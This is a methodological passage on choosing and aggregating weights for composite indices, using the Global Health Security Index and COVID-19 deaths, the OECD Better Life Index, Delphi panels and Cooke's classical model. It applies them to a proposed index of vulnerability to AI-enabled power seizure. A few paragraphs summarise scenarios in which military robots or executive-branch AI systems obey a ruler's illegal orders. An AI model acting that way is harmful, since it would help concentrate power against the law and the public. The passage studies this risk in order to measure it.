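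Equal weights are a very small change from 20% and 15%, so that result alone is weak evidence of robustness. Rost also tried an extreme change, with 30% each on research and adaptive capacity and 10% on each of the others. The rank correlation was still 0.957, but ten jurisdictions changed tier.

Most of those ten changes in tier happened because the new weights raised nearly every jurisdiction's score. Only some of the jurisdictions that changed tier also passed many others in the ranking. The new weights favor research and adaptive capacity, the two categories with the highest average scores, so the average index score rises from 33 to about 40. The boundary between "minimally prepared" and "partially prepared" is also 40. An index of vulnerability to power seizure with fixed labels such as "high risk" would have the same problem, since the average score for AI exposure could be much higher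 or lower than the averages for the other components.

The scores in Rost's index were also a larger source of uncertainty than the weights. Language models produced the scores, and people then reviewed them. Fifteen jurisdictions went through this process at least three times, and their overall scores had an average standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs. The Netherlands' score ranged from 30 to 50, a wider spread than the gap between its published score and first place. An index builder with scores this noisy would gain more from improving them than from refining the weights.

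The Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 135 countries, falls somewhere in between. Its published weights are 0.6 for AI policy, 0.3 for enabling conditions and 0.1 for the engagement of civil society. An audit recalculated the ranking with equal weights, random weights and several ways of scaling the scores. Norway came first in every version, and the top and bottom of the table generally changed little. But about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places in at least one version. Even after the team removed each country's highest and lowest result, China, which ranks 42nd, ranged from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, which ranks 77th, ranged from 48th to 79th. The weights are not the only cause of these ranges, although Adeleke and colleagues report that changing them generally mattered more than changing between the standard ways of scaling.

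### The best rank that weights can buy

A builder can also test how high each country could rank if someone chose the weights purely to help it. Lorenz and colleagues did this for the OECD's Better Life Index, which has 11 dimensions. For each of the 36 countries, they used a computer to search for whole-number weights from 0 to 5 that put the country above as many others as possible. If several sets of weights gave the same best rank, they chose the set that gave the country the widest lead over the next one down.

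| Country, 2014 | Rank with equal weights | Best possible rank | Weights that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 26 | 1 | Safety 4, education 2 |
| Spain | 21 | 1 | Health 5, work-life balance 4 |
| Germany | 12 | 1 | A mix of six dimensions, led by safety |
| Mexico | 35 | 7 | Life satisfaction only |
| Chile | 31 | 21 | Not a single dimension |

Mexico starts below Chile but can climb much further, because it does well on life satisfaction while Chile is fairly weak on everything. A country with uneven scores can gain or lose more from the choice of weights. The scores of the invented democracy P are as uneven as any country's are likely to be.

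These are limits on what anyone could achieve by choosing weights, so we can learn little from them about the effect of reasonable disagreement. On average, the best weights leave out about eight of the 11 dimensions, and few people think a good life consists of safety and education alone. Germany's first place is also fragile, since it leads by only 0.009 points on a ten-point scale. The results are most useful as a warning about indices whose builders choose the weights after seeing the scores.

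### Why some rankings barely move

Correlations between components largely explain why some rankings are stable and others are not. All 15 correlations among Rost's six categories are positive, ranging from 0.42 to 0.88, and a single principal component accounts for 71% of the categories' variance. Wilks's theorem describes this situation, so the ranking hardly depends on which category gets the extra weight.

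The effect on any two countries is easy to calculate. Suppose a builder moves an amount of weight t from component A to component B. The gap between the two countries' index scores changes by

t × (gap on B − gap on A)

Moving weight from one component to another barely changes the gap between two countries' index scores if the same country is ahead on both components by about the same amount. In the invented example, R is 60 points above P on both institutional weakness and civil-military exposure, so moving 0.1 of weight from the first to the second leaves R's lead unchanged. Moving the same weight from institutional weakness to elite concentration cuts the lead by 2 points, and moving it to AI exposure cuts the lead by 14.

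If the three political components always share the remaining weight equally, the order of the invented countries changes at three points:

| Weight on AI exposure | Order, most vulnerable first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.11 | R, S, Q, P |
| 0.11 to 0.40 | S, R, Q, P |
| 0.40 to 0.82 | S, P, Q, R |
| Above 0.82 | P, S, Q, R |

P overtakes R once the weight on AI exposure passes 0.4. Few people would defend a weight below 0.11 or above 0.82, but 0.3 and 0.5 are both easy to defend, and they rank P and R in opposite orders. A panel would therefore do better to spend its time on the weight for AI exposure than on how to divide the weight among courts, armies and elites.

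If AI exposure were strongly and positively correlated with the political components in real data, the choice of weights would matter much less. An index builder should calculate these correlations before organising a large expert panel. Even with a strong correlation, some countries would be exceptions, and these may be the ones readers care about most.

A high rank correlation for the whole index can hide large changes in individual countries' ranks. The OECD's rankings under equal weights and AHP have a rank correlation of 0.95, but the Netherlands drops five places out of 23. With Rost's extreme weights, the correlation is 0.957, but the Netherlands climbs from 19th to about 8th because research and adaptive capacity are its only two strong categories.

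A high rank correlation can hide large moves by a few countries, especially when the index covers many countries. Suppose an index of 180 countries includes ten rich democracies with heavy AI use. A new set of weights moves all ten up by 40 places, past 40 other countries that each drop by ten, and no other country moves. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.98. Reporting only that figure would suggest that the weights hardly matter, even though the ten countries that moved up might be the ones where an AI-enabled seizure is most feasible. It would be better to list the countries that move furthest and to calculate a separate rank correlation for countries with high AI exposure.

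## Whether experts know which components matter more

The ranking of the invented countries P and R depends on the weight a panel gives AI exposure, so it matters whether experts can tell which components are more important. Dawes's evidence that people combine information badly doesn't answer this question, because it concerns overall judgements. A better test is an index whose experts chose the weights before the event it was about.

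The Global Health Security (GHS) Index comes close. It scores 195 countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to disease outbreaks. Its first edition came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, built the Global Health Security (GHS) Index with Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The GHS Index's *International Panel of Experts* lists 21 panellists from 13 countries, most of whom worked in public health or infectious disease. They took part in a weighting exercise at a meeting in London in 2019. According to NTI's *GHS Index* (2019), the panel gave the most weight to detecting and responding to outbreaks (19.2% each). It gave the least (12.8%) to the "risk environment", a category that includes political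 stability, government effectiveness and infrastructure.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, countries that the Global Health Security Index rated as better prepared tended to have more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* found a correlation of 0.31 between countries' scores and their deaths per million in the first half of 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation of 0.52 among major EU countries and the United Kingdom early in the pandemic. That correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, the direction the index's builders would have expected.

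Reported deaths are a poor measure for this test because countries differ so much in how many deaths they record. High-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths up to the end of 2021 and sub-Saharan African countries about 9%, according to estimates in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024). Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. The table shows the results when the researchers correct for each problem in turn, holding national income constant.

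| Measure of deaths, 300 days into a country's epidemic | Difference in death rate for a 10% higher index score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 9% higher | 2% lower to 22% higher |
| Estimated total deaths | 1% lower | 11% lower to 10% higher |
| Estimated total deaths, adjusted for age | 10% lower | 19% lower to no difference |

*Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for 85 countries using a different measure of severity, the ratio of deaths to recoveries in the first wave. The index's categories, taken one at a time, correlated more strongly with severity than any other variable in the study, but higher scores went with greater severity. When the researchers analysed the variables together, the age of the population mattered most, followed by how early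 the epidemic arrived. Higher scores in one category, detection, still went with greater severity, but the effect was small.

An earlier study by part of Ledesma's team is more useful for judging the weights because it reports results for each category. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times. For each of 183 countries they calculated

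mortality ratio = excess deaths / (US COVID-19 death rate at each age × number of people of that age, added up over all ages)

A ratio of 2 means a country had twice as many excess deaths as it would have had with American death rates at every age. The index's correlation with excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it.

| Category | Experts' weight in 2019 | Correlation with mortality ratio |
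|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 16.3% | −0.32 |
| Detection and reporting | 19.2% | −0.25 |
| Rapid response | 19.2% | −0.34 |
| Health system | 16.7% | −0.29 |
| International norms | 15.8% | −0.21 |
| Risk environment | 12.8% | −0.59 |

The experts were right about the direction of all six categories, which fits Dawes's view that people are good at choosing variables. They did worse on relative importance, giving the lowest weight to the category with by far the strongest correlation with deaths, perhaps because politics and infrastructure were furthest from most panellists' own work. Among the other five categories, the weights have a weak positive correlation of about 0.33 with the strength of the results, but five categories are too few to show any skill.

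There are two reasons for caution about these correlations. They depend on one set of estimates of excess deaths, and Ledesma and colleagues could not reproduce them with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported deaths. Also, Scott Dowell and David Blazes, who co-wrote the study, had sat on the panel that set the 2019 weights.

National wealth may explain part of the pattern too. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found a rank correlation of −0.69 between age-adjusted excess deaths and income per person across selected countries. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* found that countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when it separated advanced economies from emerging ones. But in the 2023 study, higher scores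 still predicted lower mortality after adjusting for income.

### Would other weights have done better?

In 2021 the builders of the Global Health Security (GHS) Index switched from expert weights to equal ones. Economist Impact's *GHS Index Methodology* (2021) explains that health systems and the risk environment had proved "tremendously important" in the pandemic, although the expert panel had given them less weight than other categories. It adds that a builder who doesn't know which factors matter most should weight them equally.

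Equal weighting is an odd response to the first of these points, because it left the weight of health systems at 16.7%, or one sixth, and raised that of the risk environment by only four percentage points. The second reason is better, and the GHS Index's *Methodology* for a 2026 edition on Africa repeats it.

The experts' weights were so close to equal that the switch could hardly have changed how well the index predicted deaths. Rozeboom's formula gives a correlation of about 0.99 between indices with the two sets of weights, even if the six categories were uncorrelated and had equal spreads. In a worked example that appears in both editions, the switch moves a country's score from 75.6 to 75.5.

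The published correlations also allow a rough estimate of how other weights would have performed. If all the categories have the same spread and every pair correlates equally, the overall correlation of −0.39 implies that each pair correlates at about 0.67. The correlation between any weighted index and the mortality ratio can then be calculated from the weights.

| Weights | Correlation with mortality ratio |
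|---|---|
| Experts' weights from 2019 | about −0.38 |
| Equal weights | −0.39 (observed) |
| 50% on risk environment, 10% on each other category | about −0.50 |
| Risk environment only | −0.59 (observed) |

Other weights would have done better, but only if they had differed greatly from both sets the builders used. This doesn't justify adopting the last row, because it is the best of six categories, picked after the deaths had occurred, and all the deaths came from one disease. A pandemic that started with a laboratory accident might have made prevention look more important.

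The correlations can't be used directly as weights either. Countries with effective governments tend to have better laboratories and hospitals, so each category's correlation partly reflects the others. Government effectiveness, one rating within the risk environment, has a correlation of −0.60 on its own, which is stronger than that of the whole 171-question index. That rating may simply be a good summary of many things states need in a crisis.

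A panel can agree on nearly equal weights and still underrate the component that turns out to matter most. Such a mistake would affect an index of vulnerability to power seizure more than it affects the health index, because the six health categories mostly rise and fall together, whereas AI exposure may well correlate negatively with the political components.

### Errors that no weights could fix

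Some of the health index's failures came from indicators it left out, which have a weight of zero whatever weights the panel chooses for the others. The 2019 edition did not measure contact tracing, which Economist Impact calls "deeply important" during the pandemic, or plans for measures such as distancing.

Geography was a larger omission. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Boyd, Baker and Wilson analysed 47 islands separately from 142 other jurisdictions, using the 2019 scores, which the pandemic could not have influenced. Outside the islands, a higher score predicted lower excess mortality, even after they controlled for income and corruption. For a place with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people, a score ten points higher predicted about 27 fewer. On islands, the score did not predict excess mortality. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 193 elsewhere, a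 difference Boyd and colleagues attribute largely to islands' ability to close their borders.

An island with low scores in every category would rank near the bottom under any weights, however few of its people died. Index builders can use this to tell errors in the weights from errors in the indicators. The weights may be at fault if some reasonable set of them would have ranked a country correctly; otherwise, the builder has left something out or measured it badly. In the first studies of COVID-19, the biggest error was in the death counts rather than in the weights or indicators.

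The power-seizure index could also omit something important. None of its four components clearly covers how secure AI systems are against hackers, even though a plotter might hack and take over someone else's military robots. A panel that divides 100 points among the four components can't correct that omission, so a builder should ask the experts what is missing before asking them for weights.

The health index's builders respond to all these tests by saying that the index measures capacities and does not predict outcomes, which also depend on political decisions and chance. That is a fair defence for any single country. But if greater capacity didn't go with fewer deaths across nearly 200 countries, there would be little reason to care about the scores.

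### Weights from past coups

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so ordinary coups provide far more outcomes than one pandemic. A logistic regression on them could help divide the weight of the political part of the index among its three components.

Suppose a regression gives coefficients of 0.020 per point for institutional weakness, 0.030 for civil-military exposure and 0.010 for elite concentration. Their shares of the total are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. The builder still has to choose the weight on AI exposure from other evidence. If that weight is 0.4, the political components split the remaining 0.6 in those proportions and get 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The invented countries P and R, which tied when the three components had equal weights, now score 49 and 51.

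A regression on coup data can't estimate the weight on AI exposure, because AI exposure doesn't vary across the cases. The order of P and R still depends on that weight. Using the shares from the invented regression only raises the weight at which P overtakes R from 0.40 to about 0.41.

Even 200 coups may not be enough to divide the political weight precisely. Suppose the three political components are standardised, correlate at 0.8 with one another and all have a true coefficient of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between two estimated coefficients is then roughly

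√(2 / (200 × (1 − 0.8))) ≈ 0.22

Two equally important components could get estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 by chance alone, which would lead someone building the index to give one more than twice the weight of the other. The real margin of error would probably be wider than the calculated one, because the formula treats each year in a country as a separate case, and consecutive years are very similar.

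A model's accuracy does not solve this problem. With about 140 countries in an average year, 200 coups in 61 years is roughly one for every 40 country-years. A model that never predicted a coup would therefore be right more than 97% of the time. A more informative test is how often the model gives a higher risk to a country-year with a coup than to one without, which guessing would get right half the time. But models with quite different coefficients can do well on this test, because correlated variables can replace one another with little effect on the predictions.

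Forecasters and index builders also want different things from a regression. A forecaster should include any variable that improves the forecast, such as whether a country has had a recent coup. That variable will absorb part of the effect of an exposed army, since exposed armies are one reason countries have repeated coups. The coefficient on civil-military exposure then becomes too small to use as a weight. Reverse causation could also mislead an index builder. A ruler who fears a coup may create a separate presidential guard, so guards might appear to increase the risk even if they reduce it.

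Weights derived from coup data also depend on how the dataset defines a coup. A dataset that counts only attempts to remove the sitting ruler leaves out presidents who seize more power for themselves. Courts and legislatures are the main obstacles for such a president, but they may do little to stop a military coup. Weights from that dataset would therefore tend to underrate institutional weakness in an index meant to cover both kinds of seizure.

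### How AI could change the political weights

Weights based on past coups would also mislead an index builder if AI changed how the political components work. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country in a tense rivalry hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The military trains the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never makes clear which comes first. In some situations, the robots would follow illegal orders that soldiers might have refused.

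A calculation shows how this could change how much soldiers' loyalty matters. Suppose a plot needs ten army units and fails if any one of them refuses. Each unit decides independently, with a 20% chance of refusing in a loyal army and a 5% chance in an exposed one. Then suppose that AI systems which always obey the plotter replace eight of the ten units.

| Invented plot | Chance of success, loyal army | Chance of success, exposed army |
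|---|---|---|
| Ten human units | 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% | 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% |
| Two human units and eight AI units | 0.8² = 64% | 0.95² ≈ 90% |

With human units, the plot is five to six times as likely to succeed in the exposed army, but with mostly AI units it is only 1.4 times as likely. A builder who based the weight on civil-military exposure on past coups would be applying a result from human units to mostly AI ones. Real units don't decide independently, since officers watch what others do, but the same problem arises for any plot that needs fewer willing people.

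AI could make institutional weakness matter more or less. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a president fills the executive branch with AI systems that put presidential orders first. Officials resign in protest, but the president replaces staff with loyal AI. Refusal by civil servants would then protect a country less than it used to. But the scenario also depends on judges allowing the automation to proceed. Courts and legislatures that can set rules for military and government AI before anyone deploys it might therefore matter more than they did in past coups.

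Elite concentration might also become more important. Strikes have been one way for people outside the elite to resist a new ruler, but Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes ineffective. A country's protection would then depend more on whether several powerful groups had their own AI.

The record of past coups is a reasonable starting point for setting weights for countries where people still do most of the work of the army and the ministries, but it is a much weaker guide for countries that have automated that work. Someone building the index could show experts the weights derived from past coups and ask how they would change them for a country where AI had replaced most soldiers. If the experts' answers differed greatly from the original weights, a weighted sum with the same weights for every country would be the wrong formula.

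### When experts judge the finished index

If there are no outcomes to check an index against, its builder might show experts several versions of it and ask which looks most accurate. Abreu, Mesías and Ramajo (2021), in *Design and validation of an index to measure development in rural areas*, did this for nine regions of Portugal. They combined the same 25 indicators in three ways. The first gave the indicators equal weight within each of four themes and combined the themes with a geometric mean. The second used weights from an earlier expert panel, and the third used PCA.

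Twenty-five specialists in rural development received the scores and rankings and rated how adequate each version was from 1 to 5. The unweighted version got 88 points in total, the version with expert weights got 84, and the version weighted by principal component analysis (PCA) got 70.

The gap between the unweighted version and the one with expert weights is too small to mean much. Ten specialists rated them the same, eight preferred the unweighted version and seven preferred the expert weights. The two versions produced very similar scores, with a correlation of 0.96. They also used different formulas, with an arithmetic mean throughout in the expert-weighted version, so even a clear preference would not have shown which weights were better.

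PCA did worse more consistently, with fourteen of the specialists rating it below the unweighted version and only four above. Their main complaint was that it ranked the Azores first and Coimbra, an industrial region with a large university population, fifth, just behind Alto Minho. The ranking may well be wrong, which would fit the other evidence that PCA weights don't measure importance. But the specialists judged it by comparing it with what they already believed about the regions.

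The 25 specialists were not independent judges either, because all of them had taken part in the earlier study that selected the indicators and produced the expert weights. Abreu and colleagues conclude that the unweighted version was the most accurate, but the ratings only show which version the specialists found most plausible.

Agreement with experts would be especially weak evidence for an index of AI-enabled power seizure. Specialists on coups know that fragile states such as R have had many coups and rich democracies such as P very few, so they might reject any weights that put P above R. But the index should identify any rich democracy that has become vulnerable through its use of AI. If a panel approved only familiar rankings, the index would end up measuring ordinary coup risk.

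Experts can still help check a finished index if the builder asks for reasons instead of a general rating. The builder can check a claim such as "Coimbra has better health services than its score suggests" against data, but not a general opinion that Coimbra should be higher.

### Language models as a weighting panel

A language model could answer the same weighting questions as an expert, thousands of times and at little cost, but the index's builder could mistake those answers for the views of many independent experts. Repeated answers from one model share whatever errors it has learned, and different models are trained on many of the same books and articles. Averaging their answers would reduce random variation but would not correct a shared mistake about how much AI helps someone plotting to seize power.

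The health index shows why testing such a panel would be difficult. A researcher could ask a current model to weight the six categories and compare its answers with the pandemic's results, but the model would probably have learned from studies published after 2020. A high weight on the risk environment might then reflect memory instead of judgement. For a fair test, the researcher would have to use a model trained only on text from before the pandemic, or record the weights now and compare them with later events. Ordinary coups could provide those later events, but only for the three political components.

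Language models can help test the questionnaire even if the weights they suggest are wrong. Before paying a human panel, the index's builder could give a model several versions that reorder the components or split AI exposure in two. If the suggested weights shift a lot between versions, people may also find the wording unclear, and a small trial with human experts could check this.

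## How to represent disagreement among experts

Suppose five experts set the weights for the index. Three give AI exposure a weight of 0.2 and two give it 0.7. Each expert divides the remaining weight equally among the three political components.

| Weight on AI exposure | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (three experts) | 36.7 | 50 | 63.3 | 70.7 |
| 0.7 (two experts) | 70 | 50 | 30 | 76.5 |
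| 0.4 (the mean) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 73 |

With the mean weight, P, Q and R all score 50, because the mean is exactly the weight at which P and R swap ranks. None of the experts believes the three are equally vulnerable. Three of them think the fragile state R is much more vulnerable than the democracy P, and two think the opposite. The median weight is 0.2, which gives R 63.3 and P 36.7. The two experts in the minority could raise their weight on AI exposure to 0.9 without changing this result, so the median doesn't reflect their view.

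### Why experts disagree

Experts may give different weights because they answered carelessly, read the question differently, hold different beliefs about what makes a power seizure easier, or have different values. Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei (2023), in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM*, list similar causes: lack of information, misunderstanding, and conflict over values or priorities.

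Averaging experts' weights is a good way to reduce careless errors. An expert who means 0.3 might write 0.25 one day and 0.35 the next. If the experts' errors are unrelated, the average of 25 answers has about a fifth of the random error of a single answer. The index's builder can estimate the size of these errors by asking the same experts the same question again a few weeks later.

Averaging doesn't help when experts have misread the question. If half the panel compares single points and the other half compares the full gap between the lowest- and highest-scoring countries, the average is not a valid answer to either question. The index builder has to ask again with clearer wording or, if it is known which comparison each expert made, convert the answers.

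Different beliefs about causes are harder to deal with. A coup scholar may choose 0.2 because plots have usually failed when officers refused to join, and an AI researcher may choose 0.7 because AI could make those refusals irrelevant. If each has seen a different part of the evidence, the average may well be closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. If one camp is right, the mean of 0.4 is wrong whichever camp it is, but by at most 0.3, whereas adopting the wrong camp's weight would be wrong by 0.5. The mean is therefore a reasonable hedge, but it doesn't describe what the experts think.

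Experts may disagree about weights because their values differ. For example, one may care mainly about seizures by companies and another about seizures by presidents. An average of their weights is a political compromise, and adding more experts would not make it more accurate. The panel should agree on what the index measures before anyone gives weights.

### Arithmetic and geometric means

A builder who wants a single set of weights still has to choose a way of averaging. The arithmetic mean adds up the experts' weights and divides by the number of experts. The geometric mean multiplies the five weights for each component, takes the fifth root and rescales the results to sum to 1. For the invented panel, AI exposure gets

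(0.2³ × 0.7²)^(1/5) ≈ 0.330

and each political component gets about 0.180. Rescaling turns these into 0.38 and 0.21, and R leads P by 51.4 to 48.6.

Mohammadi and colleagues argue that builders should never use the arithmetic mean, because only the ratios between weights carry information. This is convincing if the builder averages the trade-offs themselves. For three of the experts, one point of AI exposure offsets 0.75 points of any political component, and for the other two it offsets 7, so the arithmetic mean is 3.25. If the builder instead averages the amount of AI exposure that offsets one political point, the result is 0.86, which makes a point of AI exposure worth only 1.17 political points. The geometric mean gives 1.83 political points either way.

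But in a weighted sum, the arithmetic mean of the weights themselves gives each country the average of the scores that the individual experts would give it. P's 50, for instance, is the mean of three scores of 36.7 and two of 70. The geometric mean has no such interpretation, and it lets one expert veto a component, because a single weight of zero makes the group's weight zero. The difference is often small. In Mohammadi and colleagues' own example, with five people and four criteria, no weight changes by more than 0.016.

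The choice of average matters more for raw answers to trade-off questions, which have no upper limit. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) found that errors in experts' forecasts seem to have very fat tails, meaning extreme errors are fairly common. Averages of such numbers may not stabilize, however many experts the builder adds. Suppose four experts say that one point of AI exposure offsets 1, 1, 2 and 2 points of institutional weakness, and a fifth says 100. The arithmetic mean is 21.2, but the geometric mean is only 3.3. Converting each answer into weights before averaging also limits the problem, since no weight can exceed 1.

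Mohammadi and colleagues also propose a robust version of the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of anyone whose weights are far from the rest of the group's. In their example, four people give the last criterion a weight of about 0.05 and one gives it 0.218. The method gives the dissenter almost no influence, and the group's weight on that criterion falls from 0.066 to 0.046.

Giving a dissenter less weight is sensible if they made a typing error, but the method cannot tell an error from a correct minority view. On a panel of four coup scholars and one AI researcher, it might silence the only person who knows what current AI systems can do. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend it only where the majority's opinion matters more than giving everyone an equal say. They also say a facilitator can use it to find the dissenters and bring their views into the discussion, which is probably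 the better use here.

### Combining AHP judgements

With pairwise comparisons, the builder can combine the experts' answers pair by pair and then calculate one set of weights, or calculate each expert's weights first and combine those. For the pair-by-pair method, *Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (2023) gives the formula

group answer = answer₁^r₁ × answer₂^r₂ × …

where each r is an expert's share of the say. If all k experts count equally, every r is 1/k and the result is the geometric mean.

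Combining experts' pairwise ratings with an arithmetic mean can produce contradictory results. If one expert rates AI exposure as three times as important as elite concentration and another rates it as one third as important, the mean rating is 1.67. The mean importance of elite concentration relative to AI exposure is also 1.67, so each component appears more important than the other. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it is 1 in both directions.

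*My part is bigger than yours* (2024) notes that the two procedures give the same weights if the builder also calculates weights with geometric means, taking the root of the product of each row instead of finding the eigenvector. Both procedures then only multiply and take roots, so the order of the steps doesn't matter. With the eigenvector, the results can differ if some experts' answers are inconsistent.

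Combining the answers first can also hide disagreement, which is a more serious problem. When we combine the answers of the invented expert who rated AI exposure as the most important component with those of the one who gave the opposite answer on every pair, every group answer is exactly 1. The group gets equal weights and a consistency ratio of 0, the same result as if every expert had rated all four components equally important. A builder should therefore calculate and publish each expert's weights and consistency ratio, whichever method produces the final index.

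### Whether Delphi rounds produce learning or conformity

Before averaging the experts' weights, an index builder can try to reduce disagreement through Delphi rounds. The experts answer privately, which should stop senior or forceful members from dominating.

Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and identified pressures towards consensus that remain even when Delphi panellists answer privately. For example, a panellist's confidence may signal status rather than expertise. Agreement among the other panellists also seems to have a strong influence.

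A narrower spread of answers is weak evidence that the experts have learned anything. *Modelling consensus building in Delphi practices for participated transport planning* (2015) describes a panel that ranked five options using AHP. The average overlap between opinions rose from 0.74 in the first round to 0.80 in the second, but the researchers had asked the panel to align its opinions. The group's overall ranking stayed the same.

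Experts can also converge without resolving the important disagreement. If the three invented experts at 0.2 move to 0.3 and the two at 0.7 move to 0.55, the gap between the two groups halves, but the mean stays at 0.4 and each expert ranks P and R as before.

A builder could test for conformity by showing half the panel only the other experts' reasons and the other half only their average weights. If the people who saw only the averages changed their weights just as much, the reasons probably had little effect. It would also help to ask anyone who changes an answer to name the fact or argument that changed it. A coup scholar might say, for instance, that an AI researcher had described a system able to run supply lines without staff. The rounds can stop once the answers stop changing, even if the experts still disagree.

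### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. Experts answer calibration questions alongside the questions that the researchers care about (Colson and Cooke 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The researchers know the answers to the calibration questions, or will know them soon, but the experts don't.

For each question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high estimate. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low estimate, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. Over many questions, the true values should therefore fall into the four ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula for comparing these expected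 shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N questions:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The accuracy score is the approximate probability that a well-calibrated expert would, by bad luck, get a T at least as large as the one observed. For example, if there are 20 questions and the true values fall into an expert's four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, T is 0 and the score is 1. If an overconfident expert gives ranges that are too narrow and the counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, T is about 12.4 and the score is 0.006.

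The researchers multiply this accuracy score by a measure of how informative the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't earn a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. The product sets the expert's weight, except that experts with an accuracy score below a cutoff get no weight. If the two experts were equally informative and passed the cutoff, the well-calibrated one would count more than 160 times as much as the overconfident one.

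One application concerned the cost of invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions on topics such as fish catches and spending on sport fishing in 2006, for which US agencies later published the figures. Their accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion, and two experts received all the weight. Those two experts' combined answers scored 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally, but the two weightings gave similar median estimates of the damage.

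Qualifications are a poor substitute for testing experts' accuracy. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in which only 87 of about 320 established experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. They also cite research in which experts' ratings of one another matched reputation and experience but not performance.

The evidence that performance weights improve on equal weights is less clear than it looks. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights did better in 32 of 33 studies, but they were tested on the same questions used to set them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to an earlier comparison of 45 studies, and adds that success there was measured with the same formula that produced the weights.

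Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used data from 530 experts to compare ways of producing a single best estimate. Combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights was a 46% improvement on combining their middle estimates with equal weights. Using performance weights for the ranges raised the improvement to 65%. Most of the gain therefore came from asking experts how uncertain they were, which an index builder can do without testing them to set weights.

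### What the test questions could be

Calibration questions should come from the experts' own field and be close to the real questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) adds that predictions are preferable to questions about the past. For an index of vulnerability to power seizure, a builder could ask:

- how many coup attempts a named dataset will record next year, and in how many of them part of the army will refuse to join
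- how many armies will announce by a certain date that they have deployed armed robots
- what share of the tasks in a published hacking test the best AI system will complete.

None of these questions has a weight as its answer. Someone could forecast coups accurately and still not know how many points of institutional weakness offset one point of AI exposure. Colson and Cooke warn that readers who don't see the test as relevant will reject the weights. They also note that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on people's behaviour, as the outcomes of coups do.

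The mix of questions would also matter, because a test mostly about coups would favour coup scholars and one mostly about AI systems would favour AI researchers. If the two groups disagree about how much weight AI exposure should get, whoever writes the test would largely decide that weight.

A short test is also unreliable. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation* cites one estimate that the method probably needs more than 10 questions, and another that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Related questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If violence unexpectedly rises around the world, every expert will be wrong about many regions at once. In Calleo's simulations, related questions led the usual formula to reject up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%.

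In one of Calleo's real cases, which is close to the subject of this index, a panel answered 21 questions about terrorist attacks, insurgencies and conflicts in different regions and periods. Calleo estimates that these carried as much information as about 11 unrelated questions, though the figure ranges from 8 to 15 depending on the assumptions. All 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, and the method gave 98.2% of the weight to one of them. Correcting for the overlap between questions moved 13% of the weight to two others but did not make the panel look well calibrated.

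In Calleo's simulations, choosing the cutoff that maximised the combined score concentrated nearly all the weight on one or two experts, and did little or no better than equal weights on new questions. If that happened here, one person could decide whether P or R was more vulnerable. Keeping every expert and using the scores without a cutoff did clearly better in the simulations. Even so, using the scores to set component weights would be hard to justify, because the test questions have so little to do with those weights.

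### Bayesian group models

Another approach is to estimate how much experts differ as well as what they think on average. A Bayesian group model treats each expert's answers as noisy evidence of that expert's weights, and assumes that the experts' weights vary around a group average. For experts who divide points, Mohammadi (2022), in *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems*, writes this as

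answers of expert r ~ Multinomial(wᵣ)

wᵣ ~ Dirichlet(γ × w*)

In the upper line, each expert divides points among the components roughly in proportion to that expert's weights, wᵣ. In the lower line, those weights vary around the group average, w*. A high γ means the experts' weights are close together. A computer estimates wᵣ, w* and γ together.

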